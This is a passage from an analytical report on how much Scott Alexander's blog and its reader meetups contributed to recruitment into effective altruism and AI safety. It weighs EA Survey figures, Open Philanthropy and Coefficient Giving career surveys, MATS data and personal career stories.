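When Rethink Priorities recalculated the results without these respondents, the share who first heard of effective altruism through the blog fell from 8.4% to 4.6%. Out of every 1,000 respondents, 84 first heard of it through the blog. Removing the 146 who came to the survey from the blog leaves 854, of whom about 39 first heard of it there. So about 45 of the original 84 had come to the survey from the blog.

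Those 45 are about 31% of the 146 people who followed the notice on the blog. People in that larger group were nearly seven times as likely as anyone else to have first heard of effective altruism through the blog, but more than two-thirds of them had first heard of it elsewhere.

The 8.4% figure is probably too high. Alexander has a large and attentive readership and his notice was hard to miss, so it likely reached a larger proportion of the effective altruists in his audience than the other advertisements reached in theirs. Without the notice, many of those readers would probably never have seen the survey.

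But leaving them all out makes the estimate too low. People who discovered effective altruism through the blog are probably more likely than others to still read it. If all of them had answered the survey through Alexander's link, the corrected share would be zero, however many people he had introduced. Some of those 300 people would also have taken the survey without his notice, for example through the EA Forum. Rethink Priorities used the same method for 80,000 Hours in 2020 and called it "an extreme over-correction".

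The EA Survey may also usually reach too few of the blog's readers. In 2017, McGeoch and Hurford compared their results with a survey of 5,500 Slate Star Codex readers that Alexander had run two months earlier. His survey included many more effective altruists who read the blog than theirs did, although the blog was already one of the main places where people found the EA Survey. The blog's readers in the two samples were similar in many ways, but those in the EA Survey earned slightly less, donated slightly more and were more likely to judge actions by their consequences.

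A fair estimate for 2024 therefore lies between 4.6% and 8.4%. We can narrow this range by assuming that the blog had sent 4% of respondents, as in 2018, and that they had answered like the readers it actually sent in 2024. Its first-heard share would then have been about 5.6%, very close to the 5% of 2018.

### The apparent rise after 2022

The blog's share almost doubled, from 4.4% in 2022 to 8.4% in 2024. Alexander advertised the 2024 survey, so the increase may not reflect a real change if he didn't also advertise the 2022 one.

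If he did, it had little effect. In Rethink Priorities' count of where respondents came from in 2022, the EA Forum is first with 1,033 people, followed by 80,000 Hours with 743. LessWrong has its own line with 27, and Astral Codex Ten has none. The blog's readers could be among the 141 people (4%) under "other", or among the 282 who arrived without a tag. But if the blog had sent anything like the 14.6% it sent two years later, it would surely have had its own line.

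The 2022 figure (4.4%) is therefore most comparable with the corrected figure for 2024 (4.6%). Most of the increase in the uncorrected figure probably came from the notice. There may still have been a small rise, since the correction also removes people who would have answered without the notice.

One commenter on Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022* suspected that LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten users were missing from that year's results because they spent less time on the sites that advertised the survey. If so, the 4.4% was too low, and the doubling would reflect a change from undercounting the blog's readers to overcounting them.

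The blog's share rose mainly because fewer other people answered the survey. At 4.4%, the 2022 sample contained at most about 155 people who had first heard of effective altruism through the blog, and the 2024 sample contained at most about 175. The number of other respondents fell by more than 40% between the two surveys.

### What got people involved

A larger share of respondents named the blog on the second question. In 2024, 25.4% said it was a factor in their involvement, fewer than named 80,000 Hours (59.2%), personal contact with effective altruists (45%), GiveWell (34.2%) or local groups (30.6%), but more than named LessWrong (about 20%).

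Alexander's writing is probably well suited to winning over people who first heard of effective altruism elsewhere, since he has written about it for many years alongside other subjects, and regular readers see many arguments for it without looking for them. The blog received about 7% of all ticks, but a tick from a reader for whom it was decisive counts the same as one from a reader for whom it was the fourth most important factor.

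Removing the respondents the blog sent to the survey reduces its share by a third, to 16.8%. By the same arithmetic as before, about three-quarters of the people it sent had named it as a factor. When Rethink Priorities removed the respondents 80,000 Hours had sent, that organization's share fell by only a tenth, from 59.2% to 53.2%. The influence of 80,000 Hours is therefore much easier to detect than the blog's among people who reached the survey in other ways.

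The correction also lowered the share naming GiveWell to 31.5% and raised the share naming a local group to 33.4%. This implies that about half of the respondents the blog sent named GiveWell, but only about one in seven named a local effective altruist group. Most of them seem to have become involved by reading and perhaps donating. Some may have gone to the blog's own meetups, but if so, few counted those as effective altruist groups.

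Reading the blog may do more to keep people involved in effective altruism than to bring them in. In 2019, survey respondents could name up to three things that were important for keeping them involved. Reading Slate Star Codex came third, at 20.6%, behind personal contacts (42.6%) and local groups (26.8%). Highly engaged respondents chose it about as often as they chose the EA Forum.

### The engagement gap

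People who came through the blog tend to be less involved than other effective altruists. Respondents rate their own engagement on a five-point scale. Someone at level 3 might go to a local group's events and sometimes think about effective altruism when donating or choosing a job. Someone at level 4 might have been to an EA Global conference or organized an effective altruist meetup, and someone at level 5 might run a group full time or work for an effective altruist organization. Rethink Priorities counts levels 4 and 5 as highly engaged.

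In 2024, 11.9% of less engaged respondents had first heard of effective altruism through the blog, compared with 5.4% of highly engaged ones. No other source had such a large difference. Since about 54% of all respondents were highly engaged, one can estimate how many of each source's recruits were highly engaged.

| First heard through | Less engaged respondents | Highly engaged respondents | Source's recruits who are highly engaged |
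|---|---|---|---|
| The blog | 11.9% | 5.4% | about 35% |
| 80,000 Hours | 18.2% | 13.9% | about 47% |
| Personal contact | 15.6% | 19.9% | about 60% |
| Local or university group | 6.4% | 10.1% | about 65% |

There was a similar gap in the share of respondents who said the blog had helped get them involved (31% of less engaged respondents and 20.6% of highly engaged ones). The figure for highly engaged respondents includes people who came to the survey from the blog, so the true proportion is probably lower.

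In earlier years, Rethink Priorities attributed much of the gap to timing. People become more engaged the longer they stay, so a source whose recruits are mostly recent will seem to produce less engaged people. Moss thought this partly explained the blog's results in 2019, since nearly all of its recruits were fairly recent. In a regression that controlled for other characteristics, he found that where people had first heard of the movement did not significantly predict how engaged they were.

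Timing is a weaker explanation for 2024. By then the blog and its predecessor had been running for more than a decade, and in 2022 Sleegers and Moss found no clear difference between older and newer members in how many first heard of effective altruism there. Recruits from 80,000 Hours skew much more towards newcomers, and included about a quarter of the most recent members in 2024, yet more of them were highly engaged.

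Alexander's notice probably explains some of the gap. Most of the places that advertise the survey, such as the EA Forum and the movement's newsletter, attract people who are already fairly committed. A half-hearted effective altruist who first heard of the idea from a friend may never see the survey, while one who reads Astral Codex Ten saw it at the top of an open thread. This would make the blog's recruits look less engaged than other effective altruists even if they were not. It would also explain why less engaged people were only slightly more likely to have come through the blog in 2022, when it sent few or no respondents, but more than twice as likely in 2024. Rethink Priorities could test this by repeating the comparison without the respondents the blog sent. It doesn't seem to have published that analysis, but it accepts requests for extra ones.

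Part of the gap may still be real. Reading a blog takes no commitment to a movement, whereas someone who first hears of effective altruism at a local group is already meeting its members. The scale also favours people who take part in the community, so a reader who quietly gives a tenth of their income to malaria charities may choose a lower level than a student who organizes events. In 2024, 38% of less engaged respondents said effective giving was their main way of doing good, compared with 17% of highly engaged respondents.

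This matters more for AI safety than for charity. Only 12% of less engaged respondents said their main approach was working full time on an important cause, compared with 42% of highly engaged ones. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Ballan's summary of the 2024 results, reports that engagement was also the strongest predictor of which causes people favoured. Highly engaged respondents gave more weight to risks from AI, and less engaged ones to global health and climate change. If the blog's recruits were typical of less engaged respondents, fewer of them would probably go into AI safety. They may not be typical, though, because Alexander writes so much about AI.

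### Recent help in having an impact

Rethink Priorities also asked people in 2024 what had most improved their ability to have an impact over the previous 12 months, and let them choose several answers. About 11% chose Astral Codex Ten, compared with 42% for personal contact with effective altruists, 34% for 80,000 Hours and 23% for the movement's conferences.

Here the gap was even larger, with 18.4% of less engaged respondents choosing the blog compared with 5.9% of highly engaged ones. Less engaged respondents chose the blog slightly more often than personal contacts (17.9%), while highly engaged respondents chose personal contacts far more often (60.9%). This makes sense if the blog helps people mainly by giving them ideas, since someone who already works full time in the movement probably gains more from colleagues and introductions. The gap might also be the result of sampling, because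 Alexander's notice would have brought in people who read his blog but know few effective altruists.

The blog's share of all answers to this question rose from 2.3% in 2022 to 4.2% in 2024. But in 2022 people could choose only three answers, and Alexander's notice affects this comparison too.

In a related question, respondents said where they had made a valuable new personal connection in the past year. The most common answers were conferences, existing contacts and local effective altruist groups. The published results have no figure for the blog's meetups.

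### Whether newer routes have displaced the blog

80,000 Hours introduced 3–5% of respondents to effective altruism in the 2014 and 2015 surveys and 15.8% in 2024. The share introduced by local and university groups grew from 3% in 2015 to about 8%. Sleegers and Moss listed the blog among the declining sources in 2022, as might be expected given the growth of these other sources.

The share of respondents introduced to effective altruism by LessWrong fell much more clearly, from 39.1% in 2014 to 6–7% in 2024. According to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*, the blog's share began to grow at about the time LessWrong's began to fall, in 2015, perhaps because the blog was still recruiting from the "rationalist diaspora", the people who had left LessWrong for other sites. Since 2018, the blog's share has stayed at roughly 5%, apart from higher figures in 2019 and 2024.

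A steady share is only weak evidence that the blog is still recruiting. Each survey includes people who joined at any time, so a source could keep much of its share for years after it stopped attracting anyone new. Comparing older and newer members is more useful. In 2022, the share who had first heard of effective altruism through the blog showed no clear trend from older to newer members, but newer members were less likely to name it as a factor in their involvement. That is some evidence that the blog now matters less once people have heard of the movement, perhaps because they have more courses, groups and advisers to turn to.

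A smaller share also does not necessarily mean fewer recruits. In the comments on the 2022 results, a reader asked whether older sites had become worse at recruiting, had already reached the people most likely to join, or now had many competitors. Moss replied that the number of respondents who credited GiveWell had stayed about the same, while the number who credited Giving What We Can had fallen from its peak. He did not give numbers for the blog. Multiplying the blog's share by each sample's size gives roughly 130 people in 2018, 145 in 2019, 100 in 2020 and up to 155 in 2022. These totals depend heavily on how many people took the survey, but they do not suggest that the blog had stopped recruiting by 2022.

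Newer routes can decline too. Podcasts introduced 15.2% of those who joined in 2020, mostly thanks to Sam Harris, but a much smaller share of more recent members. 80,000 Hours has since narrowed its focus to advanced AI, and one of its staff guessed in 2025 that this would make it contribute at least slightly less to the growth of effective altruism.

There seem to be no later results to check this against. Rethink Priorities planned its next full survey for 2026, but the 2024 findings were still the latest when Ballan summarized them that year. Open Philanthropy's survey of people in longtermist work dates from 2020. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026) reported in *CEA is growing again* that engagement with the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025, after two years of moderate decline. If much of that growth came from people new to effective altruism, and few of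 them found it through Alexander, the blog's share will have fallen since 2024, even if it brings in as many people as before.

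## How many people in AI safety came through the blog or its meetups

Probably only a few percent of people in AI safety would name the blog as one of the main reasons they work in the field. The best figure comes from a 2023 survey that asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four biggest influences on their careers. Nine of them (3%) listed Scott Alexander's writing. There is no comparable figure for the meetups.

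Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, ran that survey and a similar one in 2020. The 2020 results are mostly of historical interest, but the funder explained its methods in much more detail that time, which makes it easier to judge what a figure like 3% means.

### Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey

In autumn 2020, 217 people, most of them doing longtermist work or interested in it, told Open Philanthropy how they had come to do what they did. Eli Rose wrote in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the funder wanted to know which community-building efforts had helped such people, to make better grants.

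This survey was by invitation only, unlike the EA Survey. Rose and Claire Zabel asked advisers in fields such as technical AI safety, biosecurity and community-building to suggest people with especially valuable careers ahead of them. One test was whether the adviser would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organization to stop the person from being magically barred from the field. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people and offered them $200 each. Almost 90% replied, although the questions probably took about three hours.

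These results depended on whom the advisers knew. No website could skew them by sending its own readers, as Alexander's notice did to the EA Survey in 2024. As Rose pointed out, the results also came almost entirely from success stories. Someone who read the blog, thought about working on AI and chose another career would not have been invited. Nor would someone who had met the rationalists and wanted nothing more to do with them. There may be a fair number of such people, because even the respondents reported bad feelings and bad effects more often for influences linked to rationalism than for others.

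The respondents were unusually academic. In *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose 2021), 39% had a doctorate or were working on one, and 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. Rose sorted them by the kind of work they seemed likely to do, with separate categories for technical AI research and AI policy. Many were young and undecided, and about 15% had clear interests in two or more areas. The published results on influences do not separate AI from other causes, so they describe longtermist work in general.

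Rose read the "origin stories" of 217 people and tagged each with how the person first came across effective altruism or related ideas, such as rationality and existential risk. About a quarter had heard of the ideas from someone they knew. About 4%, or nine people, had come across them in a class at school or university, nearly always in philosophy. Rose was surprised that fewer, at most about eight, had found them through Slate Star Codex.

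The sample is so small that chance could easily explain the order of the two sources. The true share for classes could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. The blog's result is also compatible with that year's EA Survey, in which about 5% of respondents first heard of effective altruism through the blog. So there is no sign that the blog was a more common starting point for people with promising longtermist careers than for effective altruists in general.

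### Measuring influence

Hearing of an idea is only the start, and Rose used four measures of what had helped people after that:

- Before seeing any list, respondents wrote down everything that had increased the good they expected to do, then picked the four most important things. They could name anything, and about half of the 867 answers had no clear link to effective altruism or related ideas. Some people named their mothers.
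- Rose also counted how many people had mentioned each influence anywhere in these notes, whether or not it made their top four.
- Respondents then rated 34 organizations, writings and meeting places. An influence got 1 point if it had helped someone slightly, 3 if it had helped and 10 if it had helped a lot, and lost as many if it had hindered them.
- Finally, they named the three of these influences that had helped them most.

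Rose and Zabel also thought that some of the careers would do much more good than others, so they gave each respondent a weight, with help from their advisers. They multiplied the points for each answer by the respondent's weight. A blog got 150 points if a person with a weight of 50 said it had helped, and 100 if a person with a weight of 10 said it had helped a lot. An influence's share of the credit is its total divided by the total for all influences.

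These weights were guesses about how much good someone would do over a whole career, and they changed some results considerably. OpenAI scored much higher with the weights because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer.

Across the four measures, the strongest influences were 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, effective altruist groups, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. OpenAI, CFAR and LessWrong did as well on some measures but worse on others. Rose did not name Alexander's blog in either group.

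Written works as a whole received 20–30% of the credit, compared with 60–70% for organizations and 10–20% for groups and discussion platforms. When Rose also counted conversations with particular people, which only one measure allowed, these received about 30% of the credit and the share for written works fell to about 15%.

It is unclear whether the blog came just below the strongest influences or far below them, because Rose published only the top ten scores on each measure, partly to avoid harming the reputations of organizations that scored badly. The open questions did not reveal any popular influence that was missing from the list of 34. The closest was Wait But Why, a blog with a well-known post on superintelligence, which was important to only a few people. So Slate Star Codex was either on the list but not among the strongest influences, or off the list and important to few respondents.

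The results also depended heavily on how the questions were asked. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when respondents saw its name on a list, but 13th or 15th when they had to think of it themselves. Rose checked 50 respondents in detail and found that about a fifth contradicted themselves. They had named one of the 34 influences among their top four, then preferred a different one once they saw the list. Open questions may understate a blog's influence, since someone who has read it every week for years may have no single event to remember.

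### Why the 2020 survey could not show much about meetups

Most of the influence that respondents described dates from 2015 to 2018. Open Philanthropy had looked for people who had recently come to its attention, but they had first heard of the ideas two to four years before it noticed them. That period captures the blog's influence better than the meetups', because the blog was already popular but only two rounds of Meetups Everywhere had taken place by the end of 2018. A student who attended the first round, in spring 2017, would have had to move quickly to be on an adviser's list by 2020.

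The survey gives some idea of how much similar local groups mattered. Respondents gave university groups 65–75% of the credit they assigned to effective altruist groups. All groups and discussion platforms together received at most 20% of the total credit, so effective altruist groups outside universities received at most about 7% of the total. The blog's reader groups are mostly not effective altruist groups, so this credit probably went to others.

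The university groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received about half of all the credit given to groups. Students have usually not yet chosen a career, unlike many members of reader groups.

### The 2023 survey

Coefficient Giving published some results of its second survey in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a post by one of its grantmakers. The respondents worked at AI companies or at technical, policy and community-building organizations, or were promising early-career people. As in 2020, they named their four main influences without seeing a list. The table shows how many people named some of the most common influences.

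| Influence | Respondents (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| "Broad group" | 22 | 7% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
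| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals (online course) | 5 | 2% |

Respondents named university groups about nine times as often as Alexander, and Yudkowsky about four times as often. But only three fewer people named Alexander than named LessWrong or the philosophers Bostrom and Ord, whose work is on existential risk. He tied with the Future of Humanity Institute, which had been one of the strongest influences in 2020.

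The 3% figure may be too low. Coefficient Giving found some of its respondents through organizations that recruit and train people for the field, which made those organizations more likely to be named. Respondents also knew who was asking, which may have reminded them of programmes that the funder paid for, and 60% named at least one of these in their top four influences. Someone who read the blog at 17, joined a university group at 19, went to a conference at 20 and then did two training programmes would have to leave one out, and the oldest influence may be the easiest to forget.

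More people would surely say that the blog had played some part. About a fifth of highly engaged respondents to the 2024 EA Survey said so, though that figure is probably too high and covers effective altruists in every field. Still, it is plausible that many people in AI safety have benefited from reading Alexander but few would put him in their top four. In a field of 1,000 people, the 2023 figure would mean about 27 for whom he was a main influence, and perhaps several times as many for whom he was a lesser one.

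The full table has no separate line for the meetups. Its smallest categories have five people each, so if the meetups were counted separately, they probably had fewer than that. They may instead be included in "broad group", a label the post does not explain. Even if all 22 people in that category meant a local group, some would have meant effective altruist or LessWrong groups, so the share for the blog's groups would be well below 7%.

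The 2023 survey is better evidence about the meetups than the 2020 survey, because its answers mostly concern influences from 2020 to 2022. But the pandemic stopped the meetups for much of that period, and anyone who first attended in autumn 2022 had only about a year to change career. The number of people involved was probably small, but we can't tell from the survey whether it was three or none.

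### What newer data leave out

The routes into the field have changed since then. According to the same post, most people now doing important work in AI safety who started before 2023 came to it through effective altruism, while newcomers more often encounter AI safety directly. If so, the blog's success in introducing people to effective altruism is a weaker guide to its effect on AI safety than it used to be. Newcomers also move faster now, and the author has often seen them, including some university students, start useful work within a year of getting involved.

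Many newcomers first hear about AI safety from videos and podcasts. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, a map of the ways into the field, lists these first and also includes the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, *AI 2027* is one of several works that often introduce people to the field.

Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he played a part in bringing some people into AI safety who may never have read his blog. A survey question about "Scott Alexander's writing" would probably count some of them, while a question about Astral Codex Ten would count almost none.

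The training programmes are best placed to provide newer figures, but they have mostly studied what happens to people afterwards. MATS surveyed its former participants in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. Asked how the programme had helped them, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV and 24 professional contacts. In an earlier report, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 78% of respondents said that a publication of theirs possibly or probably would not have happened without the programme. These answers concern the last step into the field and don't show what first interested people in it.

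MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* tracks the number of applicants, their level of education and whether they are still students. About 2,200 people applied for some 120 places in summer 2026. If 3% of applicants owed their interest in AI safety to Alexander, that would be 66 people, enough to learn something from. We would learn more from asking applicants where they first took AI safety seriously, with separate answers for the blog and its meetups, than from any of the surveys so far.

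Some of those applicants probably did come straight from the blog. *MATS*, another entry in the machine-made index of Astral Codex Ten, lists six posts between November 2023 and March 2026 that mention the programme, and in one Alexander says he had advertised it the week before. A reader who applied after seeing the advertisement would have gone from the blog to a training programme without going through a meetup, a local group or effective altruism.

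The results of general surveys of people interested in AI safety, like those of the EA Survey, depend on who advertises the survey. In a comment on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, someone who had helped with a survey for the organization AI Safety Support estimated from the timing of the responses that half of the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety.

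### People who describe how they got in

Career stories can show what the blog or a meetup did for someone, which a percentage cannot, but few published ones credit either. Coefficient Giving's grantmaker asked nine people who do important work in the field how they got into it, and only one mentioned Alexander's blog.

Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, read Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* in high school, and it led to LessWrong, the Sequences and "later ACX". But Kidd did not expect advanced AI soon until coming across the idea again through effective altruism, around 2020. By then Kidd was doing a doctorate in physics and helping to run an effective altruism group at the University of Queensland. Kidd ranks that group as the most important influence, followed by Ord's book *The Precipice* and a workshop on AI risk in Berkeley. The novel is fourth, and the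 blog appears only as something the novel led to. The blog was part of Kidd's education, but Kidd does not suggest that it affected any particular decision.

Neel Nanda, who warned Buck Shlegeris in 2019 that visiting recruiters could seem patronizing, is now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind. Nanda read the same novel at 14 and found LessWrong and effective altruism through it, then went to a summer camp on rationality and later got involved in the effective altruism group at Cambridge. A call with 80,000 Hours made a career in AI safety seem less daunting and led to introductions to people in the field. Nanda nearly took a job at a trading firm, but chose a year of internships instead. The blog does not appear in this account, although nearly everyone in Nanda's circles had heard of it.

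A newcomer who is drafting a paper on how AI agents influence one another gives Alexander more credit. They write on their personal website that reading Alexander, Nanda, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research, gave them a sense of the field. A course from BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety online, then gave them a way in. They decided to help now rather than "someday" after a conversation with someone in the field, and a later talk persuaded them to do it that year. The blog played a real part, but it was one of four things they read, and they also needed the course, the conversation and the talk to move from reading to research.

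Joe Rogero, the MIRI employee, is still the best example for the meetups, though he was going to rationalist gatherings years before he came to the Philadelphia ones. Other stories that mention meetups can be misleading. A former product manager in finance who now supports researchers at MATS got involved partly through meetups in London, but those were effective altruist meetups. This person had started by giving to GiveWell-recommended charities, and was also helped by 80,000 Hours, a BlueDot course and several conferences.

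The nine people in the Coefficient Giving post were chosen to illustrate the value of programmes like those the funder supports, so they are not a fair sample. At least six named a university group, or people they had met through one, among the things that mattered most, which is unsurprising given how they were chosen. A similar post written to raise money for Alexander's meetups would no doubt have featured different people.

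One story does support Shlegeris's view of what a conversation can do. Adam Kaufman joined a reading group on AI safety at Harvard and made close friends there. At a retreat for student groups, Kaufman talked to Shlegeris in a hot tub. Kaufman thinks the conversation probably made the difference in getting a job at Redwood Research, the AI safety organization that Shlegeris runs. It was the kind of meeting Shlegeris had hoped for when he toured the blog's meetups in 2019. But the students at the retreat were already interested in AI safety, and Kaufman had spent months among people who planned to work on it.

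The post's author suspects that in-person programmes and events often work by making people take a change of career seriously when they had only thought about it "in a fairly abstract or detached way" online. That description fits many readers of Alexander's blog. A meetup could have this effect on them, but the author had in mind events where the other attendees are at a similar career stage and newcomers can talk to professionals one to one. A reader might find both at a blog meetup in Berkeley, but is unlikely to find either in most cities.

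### AI policy

The only evidence on how people entered AI policy is anecdotal, and nobody in those anecdotes credits the blog or its meetups. Both of Open Philanthropy's surveys included people in policy, but the published results do not separate their influences from those of other respondents. People who work in government may also be less inclined than researchers to write about their lives on LessWrong, so the lack of stories is weak evidence that readers have not gone into policy.

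Two of the accounts come from grantmakers who work on AI governance at Coefficient Giving. Catherine Brewer found 80,000 Hours while looking up careers online before university, then read MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* and joined the effective altruism group at Oxford. Friends there argued with Brewer about AI safety until Brewer became interested, which Brewer thinks may have saved about six months. Someone in the group recommended a summer research fellowship. Brewer then did another fellowship at GovAI, which researches how to govern AI, and went on to a job at Open Philanthropy.

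Julian Hazell also credits the GovAI fellowship and a career development grant from the funder that now employs Hazell. Hazell would probably have found a way into AI governance anyway, but thinks they made it happen much faster.

The third account comes from outside the funder. In *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy operations*, Lucie, a software engineer in France, describes finding a job in the field within about three months of starting to look. The job involved organizing international events where policymakers could hear about the risks of AI, including one alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris.

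Lucie's story has much of what supporters of local groups hope for. Lucie lived in a group house with effective altruists, two of whom worked on AI safety. Lucie had also spent two years in the French effective altruism and AI safety communities and volunteered at CeSIA, a French AI safety organization, doing odd jobs nobody else was doing. When someone needed an organizer who spoke French, knew about AI safety and could start at once, CeSIA's director recommended Lucie. Lucie had already seen the advertisement but ignored it because it asked for a student with event-planning experience. Paris also has a group of the blog's readers, but Lucie does not mention it.

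## Whether the blog or the meetups changed where people ended up

Julian Hazell thinks a fellowship and a grant only sped up a move into AI governance that would probably have happened anyway. Much of the disagreement about Alexander's blog and its meetups is about whether they also only sped up moves that people would probably have made anyway. Someone who believes this can accept every figure on how many recruits read the blog and still conclude that it made little difference.

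Alexander's writing probably changed some readers' careers, but nobody has measured how many. Nobody seems to have published even a simple comparison of readers who attend meetups with readers who don't.

People who would have found these ideas anyway might have found them later without the blog. According to Rose, respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at age 20, on average, but thought 16 would have been the best age to do so. A blog that reaches some people in their teens could therefore help even if all of them would have found the ideas at university. In that case, its counterfactual effect would be a few extra years of work per person, much less than a whole career.

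### People who were already inclined

The blog attracts people who already like this kind of thinking. *A taxonomy of EA origin stories*, a 2015 post, gives its author's impression that most effective altruists had accepted the movement's ideas before they heard its name. Some had called the ideas utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. The author also suspected that people who find LessWrong usually share its outlook already.

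But an inclined person can still need direction. A commenter on that post described deciding as a first-year student to live on as little as possible and give away the rest. They patched their clothes and drank seven cups of tea a day to keep off hunger. A few months later they met Jason Matheny, an early effective altruist, because their mother worked for him. He got them thinking about which charities did the most good and eventually introduced them to 80,000 Hours. Without Matheny, the student would still have been generous but might not have become an effective altruist. Alexander may have influenced readers who were already worried about the future in the same way.

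The influences also overlap. *2022 Survey Results* reports that 47.8% of the 186 people who answered LessWrong's 2022 survey had also taken Alexander's. Of the 558 people who answered LessWrong's survey in late 2023, 34% considered themselves members of the blog's community and another 34% said they "sorta" did. About 16% had found LessWrong through a link on the blog, more than had found it through a friend.

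A survey that asks people to tick what led them into AI safety can't show whether they would have got there without the blog. A reader of the blog might also read LessWrong, listen to a podcast about AI and have a friend at MIRI. This person would tick all four boxes whether any one of these influences would have been enough or all four were needed. Taking away the blog would make no difference in the first case, but in the second it would have kept the person out of AI safety, as would taking away any of the other three.

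People also misremember how they found the movement. Some respondents to the EA Survey credited the blog with introducing them to it years before the blog existed, and it is harder still to judge what one would otherwise have done. In a 2025 poll, effective altruists said whether they would be doing less good if they had never come across the movement. One had given nothing to charity before reading MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, and later taught strategy at a Russian school for charities. Another thought the movement's only real effect had been to make them stop eating eggs, since they could have learned the rest elsewhere, such as in a first-year university class. The second answer is more useful because this person thought about the alternatives, which someone who ticks "Astral Codex Ten" in a list may not have done.

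People who left are mostly missing from the data. LessWrong's survey had 1,090 respondents in 2011 and about 1,200 in 2012, but *2012 Survey Results* estimates that only about 500 people took both. Many of the others may have lost interest or just not seen the second survey. Two of the author's friends in the community missed it, one because she mostly used the chat channel and the other because they mostly went to meetups. An online survey can therefore undercount keen meetup attendees as well as people who have left.

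It is hard to know which way this biases the results. After the collapse of FTX, a reader of *FTX Community Response Survey Results* asked whether the sample was missing people who had left effective altruism over the scandal. The analysts replied that the people hurt most by the scandal might have been either more or less willing to answer. The meetups may also have put off a few people who would otherwise have joined, as a dull one put off JacobT in 2019. A full estimate of the counterfactual effect would subtract these people, but they don't appear in the career stories.

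### An illustrative estimate for 2019

The 2019 round has the most data, so the following example uses it to illustrate how much can be learned from the existing figures. The example should not be quoted as a measurement.

The only retention figure comes from 2017, when at most 17% of newcomers to two established groups came back for the next meeting. During the 2019 round of meetups, 339 people signed up for mailing lists. If 17% of them stayed, the round gained about 58 people.

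Attendance gives another estimate. The round drew 1,476 people, about 2.3 times the usual 640 or so, which means roughly 830 were extra. If 17% of those extra people stayed, the round gained about 140. The two estimates should not be added, because many of the same people are in both.

| Assumed retention | Based on 339 sign-ups | Based on 830 extra attendees |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 17 | about 42 |
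| 17% | about 58 | about 140 |
| 30% | about 102 | about 250 |

Every input is weak. In *SlateStarCodex Meetups Everywhere*, 17% was the better result, so a typical group may have been closer to the first row. Even the 17% may include people who came back only once. The third row allows for new groups, which might keep more people.

The sign-ups are an undercount, while the estimate of extra attendees could be too high or too low. Dividing the total by 2.3 assumes every city had a regular group, but in cities without one, everyone who came was new. On the other hand, some of the extra people were surely old members who turn out only for big events, and those who came to see Alexander had less reason to return after he left.

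Nobody knows what share of newcomers went into AI safety because of the meetups. If it was 1% of the 58 to 140 newcomers, that would be about one person, and 5% would be three to seven. No published evidence favors either rate. Retention may also be the wrong measure, since Buck Shlegeris hoped that a single long conversation could change someone's plans. A person who had such a conversation, took a job in Berkeley and never went back to the local group would count as a failure.

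### Reading and meeting

80,000 Hours (2014) tried to separate the effect of reading its material from the effect of meeting people. Of 206 people who had answered its survey, 63 said that engaging with the organization had significantly changed their career plans, and could explain how. About a third of the changes came from reading its website alone. Coaching, events and conversations with people in the community also contributed significantly.

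This is good evidence that reading alone can change some people's plans. Most of the other two-thirds had presumably read the website too, so the survey doesn't show that meeting people caused their changes. It is also twelve years old, and it recorded changes of plan, which may not have led to changes of career. Alexander's essays may be less likely to change readers' plans, since 80,000 Hours writes mainly to help people choose a job and he usually doesn't.

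There is some evidence that Alexander's readers act on what they find through the blog. In the 2025 reader survey, he looked at Americans who had voted and whose city had a voting guide. About half said the guide had changed their vote, 30% were not convinced by it and 20% hadn't known about it. Astral Codex Ten puts the total at about 500 changed votes. Voting differently takes far less effort than changing career, and the answers are self-reported. But people can much more easily say whether a particular guide changed a recent vote than what led them into a field ten years ago.

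The blog also reaches many more people, with about 125,000 subscribers, while a round of meetups probably draws about 2,000. For one round to have as much total effect as the blog, it would have to affect the average attendee about 60 times as much as the blog affects the average subscriber. Counting everyone who has ever attended narrows the gap, but if they number at most a quarter of the subscriber count, the factor is still at least four. A conversation could well have four times the effect of a subscription, especially if the subscriber rarely opens the emails. Sixty times is harder to believe, though one or two big career changes among attendees could account for much of the difference.

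The meetup rounds depend on Alexander's writing, but most people would still read him if there were no rounds. The blog's counterfactual effect therefore includes whatever the meetups achieve, and the meetups' effect is only what they add for people who already read the blog or came with a friend who did.

### Attendees and other readers

Data for a first comparison already exist. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey Results 2020* (2020) describes a survey in which Alexander asked 8,043 readers whether they had ever been to a meetup and how much they had enjoyed it. He also asked whether they identified as rationalists or effective altruists, and whether reading the blog had been "a major contributor" to various changes in their lives. Astral Codex Ten's *2022 ACX Survey Results* lists the same topics and a question about the chance that AI will destroy humanity before 2100.

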